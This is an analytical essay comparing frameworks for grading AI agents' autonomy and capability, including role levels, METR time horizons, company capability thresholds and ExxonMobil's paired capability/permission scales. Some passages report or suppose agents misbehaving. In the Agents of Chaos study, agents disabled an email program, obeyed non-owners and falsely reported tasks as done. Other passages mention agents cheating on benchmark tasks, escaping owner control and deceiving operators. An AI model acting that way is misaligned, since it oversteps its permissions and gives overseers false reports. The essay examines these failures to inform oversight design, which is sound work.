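Later authors have adopted the five levels more readily than the certificates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It placed ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at levels 4 and 5. Many products spanned several levels, such as ChatGPT Agent, which ranged from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer set them up, and at level 5 once they were responding to triggers such as a change in a database.

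The index shows that people can apply the levels to real products without testing the products, which is useful when developers publish so little. But Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers say about their agents and did not run experiments on how the agents behave. Feng also helped write the index, so it doesn't show whether people who had no part in creating the scale would agree on the grades.

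The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a method for companies to rate the risk of their own agents, gives the levels more weight. The person filling in the assessment picks one of the five levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. Level 5 puts an agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores.

This works badly for a small language model that does the restart script's job. ARC would put it in the highest tier, although it can only restart a server. The coding agent at level 4 could land in a lower tier if its other scores were moderate. Feng and colleagues never said that a level measures risk by itself, and Zheng and colleagues criticize the Feng framework for lacking a systematic way to weigh an agent's abilities or the consequences of its actions.

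Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the levels for public bodies and other regulated settings, and change level 5. In their version, the agent runs by itself, but the human monitors it and can intervene. In Feng and colleagues' version, the human can only switch the agent off. Safin and Balta's definition covers more of the agents that organisations would want, and it fits the overnight billing agent well. However, two authors can now use "level 5" and disagree about whether anyone can correct the agent.

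### Grading by how much of the program the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much control the model has over what the program does next. In a conventional program, the developer's code has all of that control, and an agent's level rises as more of it shifts to the model.

| Level | What the model controls | Example in a billing department |
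|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program prints the model's summary of a complaint |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program follows | The model sends a complaint to billing or to technical support |
| Tool call | How the program runs the developer's functions | The model chooses to search the logs, and for which dates |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | The model keeps choosing steps until it finds the cause |
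| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, since it writes and runs new code | The model writes a correction and runs it |

The coding agent is at the top of this scale in both settings because it writes and runs code whether or not the engineer approves each command. The language model that looks after the server only chooses between restarting it and doing nothing, so it is a router, the second-lowest level. Feng and colleagues would reverse this order for the daytime setting, putting the server agent at level 5 because nobody is involved, and the coding agent near the bottom because the engineer supervises it closely.

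Their scales differ because Mitchell and colleagues grade an agent by how much control the developer has handed over to the model, while Feng and colleagues grade it by how much the user has handed over. The two often increase together, and Mitchell and colleagues say their rising levels reflect less input from users as well as less code from developers. The two differ when an agent must ask for approval, because the user then decides whether it goes ahead while the model still controls the rest of the program's flow.

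Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level of their scale. They collected claims about agents from research, product pages, industry surveys and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value is affected as the model takes more control. A mistake that would spoil one answer at a low level can spread through many steps at a higher one. Some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, also grow.

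At the first four levels, the agent can use only what the developer has supplied, so the developer can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. The most important step in the argument is that an agent writing and running its own code might create another way to contact them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people should always keep some control, even over a future AI with general human-level abilities. They recall a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

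This argument identifies possible failures, but there are no measurements of how often they occur at each level. It is also unclear which agents the argument rules out. The table of levels classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which now includes ordinary coding agents, even when an engineer approves every command. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for agents that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and they favour semi-autonomous agents that people keep some control over. Under this narrower definition, a coding agent with firm limits could be acceptable.

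The narrower version is more convincing, because developers can set limits outside the agent's own code. Safin and Balta describe tools that check each request and reject any that breaks the rules, whatever the model attempts. If every refund had to go through such a tool, the billing agent could write any program and still be unable to issue a refund above a set amount. The objection then applies mainly to agents that can get around their limits, and a grade on either scale is little help in determining whether a particular agent can.

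### Turning autonomy down and up

Some ways of lowering an agent's autonomy demand more of the agent than others. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step and waits for a person, however confident the agent is. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for example because the instructions contradict each other. A developer can add a checkpoint before deployment to almost any agent, but escalation, like a car's request that the driver take over, works only if the system recognizes its own limits. A developer therefore can't turn a weak agent into a good level 3 agent just by telling it to consult the engineer more often.

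Checkpoints also become less practical as jobs get longer. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that users don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Developers can still require approval on a long job, but doing so may remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

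If more autonomy only means less human involvement, a developer can raise an agent's autonomy simply by deleting checkpoints, though the agent may then do the job badly. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. In one version of the design, an expert had to confirm every email. The developers left this checkpoint out of the final system once the sorting was accurate enough that they expected few documents to be sent to the wrong department. The agent still passes documents to an expert when its confidence is low. The developers could have removed the checkpoint earlier, but more documents would have been misdirected.

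Safin and Balta conclude that a task may need level 4 oversight with a weaker model and be safe at level 5 with a stronger one. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper bound on the autonomy an organisation should allow. Feng and colleagues concede part of this. They say a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, and their proposed test assigns a level according to the least help an agent needs to succeed.

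Agents often work with less autonomy than that ceiling allows, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the users and their projects were changing too, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. But it supports a weaker version of Feng and colleagues' claim, in which developers and users can raise autonomy without a better model until they reach the limit of what the current one does reliably. Beyond that limit, more autonomy mostly leads to more mistakes.

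### When users change the settings

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to operate, but users often change that design. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, although the developer's default at the time was to ask for permission. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

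A user can also take on several of the five roles in a single session. Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which makes the user a consultant. Another 23% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, or to get approval, which makes the user an approver. When users interrupted Claude Code, 7% of the time it was to do the next step themselves, as a collaborator would. The software can also change the user's role. If the automated reviewer in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

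One possible reply is that developers design the whole range, including the settings. SAE International deals with a similar problem by grading each feature of a car separately, and one could likewise give each mode of a coding agent its own level. That works for modes that stay as the developer made them, but less well once an engineer has added a dozen rules about which commands to allow, because the developer never designed or tested the resulting mode.

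It also matters who changes the settings. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) object in *From Tool to Agent* that in frameworks like this one, developers set the autonomy first and the human's role follows. They interviewed 16 people who use AI at work, and point out that people may not have chosen the autonomy of the systems they work with. Bankers in the study had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. The billing engineer could be in a similar position, since an administrator can fix the default mode for a whole organisation or switch auto mode off. "User" covers both the person who picks the level and the person who has to work with it, and they may want different things.

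The issuer of a certificate therefore has to decide whether to certify a product or a particular installation of it. A certificate gives the maximum level, which for a coding agent sold with a mode that never asks permission is at or near level 5 for every customer. The billing company's auditors could not learn from such a certificate how its engineers work. A certificate for the company's own installation would be more informative, but only if the company had locked the settings so that no engineer could turn off approval for deployments.

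## Grading agents by what they can do alone

The main argument for capability-based levels is that they still hold when people stop reading the approval prompts or someone removes them. A grade based on the engineer's role depends on the agent's settings, so anyone who can turn off approvals can move the billing agent from near the bottom of the scale to the top in a few seconds, without changing the model or testing it again.

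Suppose a criminal takes over the billing agent and its passwords, and tells it to send refunds to accounts the criminal controls. The approval rule no longer protects the company, so the human's role doesn't limit the loss. The size of the loss now depends on whether the agent is capable of working out how the refund system operates and making false refunds look ordinary. An agent that can't do this won't steal much, however many permissions it has.

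Safin and Balta similarly distinguish approving an action from undoing it. Designers decide whether a person must approve a refund, but that decision doesn't change how hard it is to get the money back. If the approval step fails, the company still has to deal with the same irreversible action.

However, a low capability grade is reassuring only about harm that takes skill, such as theft or sabotage, and not about accidents. An agent with the right password can delete a customer database by mistake, and a weak agent is more likely to do so than a strong one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, expect the risk of botched tasks to fall as systems reach expert level, while the risk of mass job losses grows. They expect the most extreme risks, such as an AI system deceiving its operators, mainly above expert level.

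### Performance, generality and a list of roles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to replace that single threshold with levels, partly because the SAE levels had made it easier to discuss progress in self-driving cars. Two of their principles make the scheme a capability scale. One is to grade what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it works inside. The other is to grade its potential, so a system can reach a level before anyone deploys it.

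The result is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Performance is how well the system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowd work by humans |
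| 1: emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5: superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

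To be rated at a given level, a general system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, but rated them emerging overall because they did worse on most other tasks.

Someone placing the billing agent on this grid would compare it with engineers who repair payment software, but Morris and colleagues supply no test. They do not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass, although they expect the share to be very high. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, gives the scheme only partial credit for testability.

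Later work often takes up the grid alone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), for example, inserts a "broad" column between narrow and general. But Morris and colleagues also published a separate list of autonomy levels, and those levels are roles:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | The human does everything | None |
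| 1: tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3: collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4: expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does parts of the work | Expert AGI |
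| 5: agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

In their terms, capability "unlocks" a role, meaning that people could probably deploy an AI system in that role successfully. Designers and users still choose the role, and they may have good reasons to choose less autonomy than the system could handle. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learners and examiners will need cars that leave the driving to a person.

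The scheme is therefore less purely capability-based than its reputation suggests. Morris and colleagues think capability and role together give a better picture of risk than capability alone, which puts them closer to Feng and colleagues than to anyone who would judge an agent's autonomy by a benchmark score. The two papers disagree mainly about how much capability limits the choice of role. Morris and colleagues tie each role to a minimum level of AI, while Feng and colleagues say role and capability needn't be tightly linked.

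Autonomy depends less on general capability when the job is easy. A small language model can restart a server unattended for months, though it is far from a virtuoso AGI. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a general system may be ready for more autonomy on the tasks it does well. Their last column is best read as a forecast for broad, demanding work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

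*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a numerical measure of capability that rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR first pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

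Next, agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times per task. METR connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and tests the combination on a smaller set of tasks first. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores. The horizon therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold, and a company that uses the same model with a poor scaffold will get less out of it.

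Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here slopes downwards, because agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Take an invented agent that attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, six times each:

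| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 57 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has h at about four hours and b at about 1, which gives the agent a 50% time horizon of about four hours and an 80% time horizon of about one hour. Both horizons come from the same curve, not from separate tests.

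Suppose this is the billing agent, and the engineer who wrote the payment code could repair the double charge in an hour, but a newcomer would need four. The newcomer's time is the right one to look up on the curve, because METR's professionals had never seen the software before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The better estimate of the agent's chance of success is therefore 50%, rather than the 80% the curve gives for a one-hour task.

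Time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, but the name can be misread as how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may take well under four hours to complete a task that takes a person four.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The billing company would want to know which of these groups its repair belongs to, but it can't learn that from the horizon.

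### From two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

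These figures are for a 50% success rate. Metavert lists Opus 4.6's 80% horizon as about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A company that lets an agent change its live billing system overnight would probably want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

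The long horizons are also the least certain. METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates.

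Choices in the analysis affect the estimates more as models complete most of the available tasks. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's.

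The steady doubling time helps with forecasting, but a grade depends on the length of the horizon itself. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for agents with a horizon of eight hours or more. With an error of that size, an agent measured at eight hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about three and a half to eighteen hours, so many agents near the threshold would get the wrong grade.

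Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes a human also don't represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Levels based on time horizons should not just go up by one for each tenfold increase.

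The largest gap is in the kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

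The billing repair involves both kinds of work. Whether the corrected code stops the double charge is easy to check. Whether to refund customers at once, and what to tell them, is a matter of judgement. A long horizon on software tasks is decent evidence that the agent can do the coding, but weak evidence that it should decide about the refunds. (Real use may show a wider gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart exceed the 80% horizons OpenAI and Google see internally by factors of 33 and 41.)

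### Noticing when to hand over

An agent that works alone also needs to recognize when it should stop. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as an ability a general system must have, and they doubt that their collaborator, expert and agent roles would work well without it. Time horizons don't measure this ability, because METR scores whether the agent completed the task. An agent that stops and explains why it can't continue fails the task, as does one that breaks something.

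Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is about AI teammates that override human instructions, and it grades their autonomy from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). A level 1 agent only supports a person, as autocorrect does. A level 2 agent occasionally acts by itself, a level 3 agent has limited autonomy, and a level 4 agent has full autonomy within constraints. Mirsky also describes what disobedience would mean at each level. For example, a level 2 agent might ignore a mistaken input, a level 4 agent would have to break one of its constraints, and a level 5 agent would have to reject its whole mission.

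*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains the step that matters most here, from level 2 to level 3. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a job by itself, and at level 3 it must also notice when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person without being told. A level 3 car must do something very similar, but SAE International defines the car's level by what the maker designed it to do, while Shapira and colleagues judged their agents by how they behaved.

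Six agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants. Each agent operated around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command, install software and rewrite its own operating instructions. Twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

One agent had to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program entirely, without properly checking whether the information was gone. Other agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, or reported that they had finished a job when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents appeared to be at level 2, because they could send emails and run commands but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their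 owners.

The agents often asked for help, and they tended to request detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act autonomously. They rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them pursue a goal by themselves, though faults in those features may explain part of this. But to meet the level 3 condition, an agent has to watch for its own limits and hand over control before it causes damage. An agent that gets stuck and waits doesn't meet this condition, nor does one that asks routine questions but disables its email program without asking first.

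Role-based and capability-based grades differ sharply for these agents. Their owners had given them permissions suited to a highly autonomous system, but Morris and colleagues had listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Two of the six ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon. So an agent can do very well on long software tasks and still lack the ability to work safely unsupervised. Capability has several parts, which is one reason *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately from autonomy.

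The level 2 verdict is a judgement rather than a test result. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their eleven case studies show that such failures happen but not how often. Mirsky also co-wrote the study, so the study can't show whether outsiders would apply the scale the same way. Still, one agent that disables its own email is enough to refute a claim that agents of this kind reliably recognise their limits.

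### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, AI companies set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, graded models using levels inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. According to Morris and colleagues, each level identified dangerous capabilities and the measures for containing or deploying a model that had them. The best models at the time were at the second level.

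OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical needed them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, used "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it. (The EU's AI Act relies partly on a cruder sign of capability, the amount of computation that went into training.)

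Google DeepMind's definition applies the argument about the criminal and the billing agent as policy. The company first asks what the model could do without safeguards, then chooses safeguards based on the answer. If human approval counted towards the grade, a company could make a dangerous model look harmless by adding an approval step, and the low grade would then be a reason to leave out other protections.

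Thresholds for AI research come closest to grading autonomy. Versions of Anthropic's policy from 2024 and 2025 included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its current policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In early November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times and notes that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

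A role-based level could fail to reflect this change at all, because the pace of progress could double while a researcher approves every experiment and each agent keeps its low autonomy level. But the threshold doesn't measure what an agent can do alone either, since the pace depends on researchers and models working together. With this threshold, the companies have moved from grading a model by itself towards grading its effect on an organisation.

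### The one-approval objection

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues argue that safety frameworks should consider levels of autonomy as well as capabilities. Their reason is that an agent may stay below a revenue threshold only because it needs one approval.

The best reply is that a well-written threshold shouldn't count an approval as help, because a person who clicks "yes" gives the agent permission but adds no skill. Testers can separate permission from skill by replacing the person with a program that approves every request. Some coding agents already allow this through a mode that skips permission checks. If the agent earns just as much money with the automatic approver, the person contributed nothing to its capability, and it crosses the threshold just as the agent that needs no approval does.

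Suppose an agent repairs websites for paying customers, and its owner approves the invoice at the end. If approval were automatic, the agent would earn the same amount, so its need for approval is no reason to treat it as less capable. Now suppose the owner of a second agent turns down half the jobs because the agent would fail at them. If those jobs were approved automatically, refunds would wipe out the agent's earnings. The second agent deserves the lower grade because it relied on its owner for judgement it lacked.

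Some kinds of help fit neither description. To get paid, the agent may need a bank account that only a person can open. Opening the account takes little skill, but the agent can't earn anything without it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed a lot of human help even to set up email accounts, although one configured an email service largely by itself over several hours.

Whether testers should open an account for the agent depends on the danger the threshold is for. A criminal misusing the agent would open one, so testers should provide an account when testing for misuse. If the concern is an agent that has escaped its owner's control, they should not provide one unless the agent could plausibly persuade or pay someone to open it. The same agent can therefore cross the threshold for misuse but stay below the one for escape. A threshold defined only as earning money "alone" doesn't distinguish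 these cases, so the framework needs to list the help that testers will provide.

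## Two scales instead of one

A capability grade shows what the billing company's agent could do if every approval failed, but not whether the engineer should stay at work until the agent has deployed its fix. A role-based level covers the engineer's duties but not what the agent could do without the engineer. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil therefore record capability and permission separately. They compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

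Separate records of the agent's ability and the human's role matter most when the company installs a better model. If one number covers both, the better model raises it, and the agent may gain freedom that nobody decided to give it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of tasks it can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. By that definition, the upgrade makes the billing agent more autonomous even if the engineer still approves every command.

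The distinction is older than language models. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separated two everyday meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine manages without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. A Roomba vacuums a room without assistance, while NASA's engineers tightly controlled the Mars Rover, even though the rover was far more sophisticated.

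### The ExxonMobil procedure

Zheng and colleagues use five levels of capability (C1 to C5) and five of allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). Each capability level has a highest permission, shown here in the same row:

| Levels | What the agent can do | The most it may do | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, A1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply, and return a result when called | Carry out one small task each time a person calls it | "Hands on" |
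| C2, A2 | Reason well enough to help with a decision | Give advice, which people then act on | "Instructions on" |
| C3, A3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out a series of steps under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| C4, A4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step | "Mind on" |
| C5, A5 | Also monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand | "Mind off" |

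Assessors first grade the agent's capability from what it can observably do, ignoring company policy. They then start with the highest permission level for that grade and ask whether the risk is acceptable. The answer depends on the possible impact, whether the company can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they go down a level and reassess the risk. If it is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to end up between A1 and A3.

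(Going down a level doesn't always take away power to act. An A2 agent can only advise, while an A1 agent can carry out a small task when someone calls it.)

One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in the sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent passes a user's request to three specialised agents. The first locates the gap, the second reads the job logs to find the cause, and the third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues grade each specialised agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents turn a broad goal into a plan and carry it out.

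The system's capability would allow A4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because people can check the repaired data against an independent record, each specialised agent reasons for only three or four steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. They would also accept A2, where the system recommends repairs and people run them. The company can move between A2 and A3 without regrading the system's capability.

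The independent record is probably the most important of these reasons. People can reverse a bad repair only after they notice it, and unnoticed errors are one of the dangers that led ExxonMobil to choose A3.

Another system helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can do C3 work, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise (A2). There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a choice of the wrong size once the equipment is down the well.

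The two deployments show that a large company can carry out the procedure and explain the result. Zheng and colleagues say the deployments demonstrate that the framework is effective at managing risk, but this overstates the evidence because there is no comparison with agents that went through some other review. They leave for later work the question of whether different teams would give the same agent the same levels.

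### Two grades for the billing agent

Given the goal of stopping the double charges, the billing agent finds the cause, plans a repair, writes the code and tests it. That makes it C4, where Zheng and colleagues place advanced coding agents. It isn't C5, because it stops once the job is done instead of monitoring the billing system and adapting to what it finds. The highest permission to consider is therefore A4.

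At A4, the engineer would set the goal and the limits, then let the agent deploy without approval. A bad deployment could charge thousands of customers wrongly. The company could restore the old code in minutes, but it would still have to return the money. A4 also depends on a person being available to deal with exceptions, but the only engineer was asleep during the billing agent's night shift. A cautious assessor would go down to A3.

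At A3, the agent can edit and test code by itself, because the engineer can easily restore an earlier version. Zheng and colleagues use the same example and contrast it with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant. The engineer would have to approve deployment. If the company considers that risk acceptable, the record is C4/A3. The daytime setting fits this record, although approving all forty commands is stricter than A3 requires. The overnight setting gives the agent more autonomy than A3 allows.

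A new model might change the C4 rating, but the A3 rating would stay until somebody decided to change it. If the company kept the same model but hired an on-call engineer and built an automatic way to detect wrong charges and restore the old code, it could reconsider A4.

But writing down A3 doesn't stop the agent from deploying. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a language model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to prepare a valid order for a broker and request its execution. The paper therefore places the check at the point where a consequential action would take effect, rather than relying on the model to stay in its role. For the billing agent, that point is the deployment tool.

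### When a weak agent can safely work alone

The procedure gives a strange result for the small language model that restarts the billing server. The model can detect whether the server is responding and choose whether to restart it, which puts it at C1 or at most C2. At C1 it could act only when someone called it, and at C2 it could only recommend a restart. If the server failed at night, the company would have to wake an engineer to restart it, even though a script has done this safely for years.

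Zheng and colleagues also write that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom "within a tightly constrained scope". This exception is sensible, but their table of highest permissions omits it, so two assessors could read the same paper and reach opposite conclusions about the server agent.

The cap makes sense for work that takes skill, since an agent that can't plan a repair won't do it any better without supervision. But capability mainly affects how likely an agent is to fail, and the company also has to consider how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the server agent restarts the server unnecessarily once a week, delaying payments by a minute each time, while one in fifty of the billing agent's deployments charges thousands of customers wrongly. The server agent may well fail more often, yet it needs much less supervision. This suggests treating capability as part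 of the risk assessment rather than as a separate cap.

A practical argument for keeping the ceiling anyway is that a team with a deadline can convince itself that almost any risk is acceptable, and a fixed limit is harder to dispute. A company could keep the limit as its default and allow written exceptions for agents whose tools restrict them to one harmless job.

Another solution is to grade an agent's capability separately for each task. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough. They conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. The server agent would then get a high grade for restarting servers, and the cap would no longer limit it. But the company would need a new grade for every new task, whereas Zheng and colleagues want decisions that it can reuse.

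Eide and Holt (2026) accept that disadvantage in *ARC*, a robotics proposal from the company Wybe Labs. They attach each permission to one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot may therefore work with little supervision in a warehouse but need much more in a care home, even though its capability is the same. Permission also depends on the robot's record. To work with conditional autonomy near people in a care institution, for example, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. If its record later gets worse, it automatically drops a level.

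Eide and Holt call these numbers informed proposals rather than tested values. The method suits the server agent better than ExxonMobil's table does, because months of logs from one server are good evidence that the agent can keep restarting that server but no evidence that it can repair billing code.

### How separate the scales are

Five levels on each scale would give 25 possible combinations, but ExxonMobil's cap allows only 15. An agent with permission A5 must also have capability C5, so its capability grade adds no information. An A1 agent could have any capability. The scales are therefore separate but not independent. This matters little to an organisation that only wants to change permission below the cap, as ExxonMobil can with its data system.

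A bigger problem is that design choices affect the capability grade. One reason Zheng and colleagues don't grade the data system C5 is that its developers deliberately kept its chains of reasoning short. The oil-field system is C3 partly because its supervising agent follows an established workflow. The developers might be able to remove these restrictions without a better model. A criminal who took over either system might also be able to remove them, and the capability grade would then understate the danger. It would be safer to test capability with all removable restrictions off and record the restrictions under permission.

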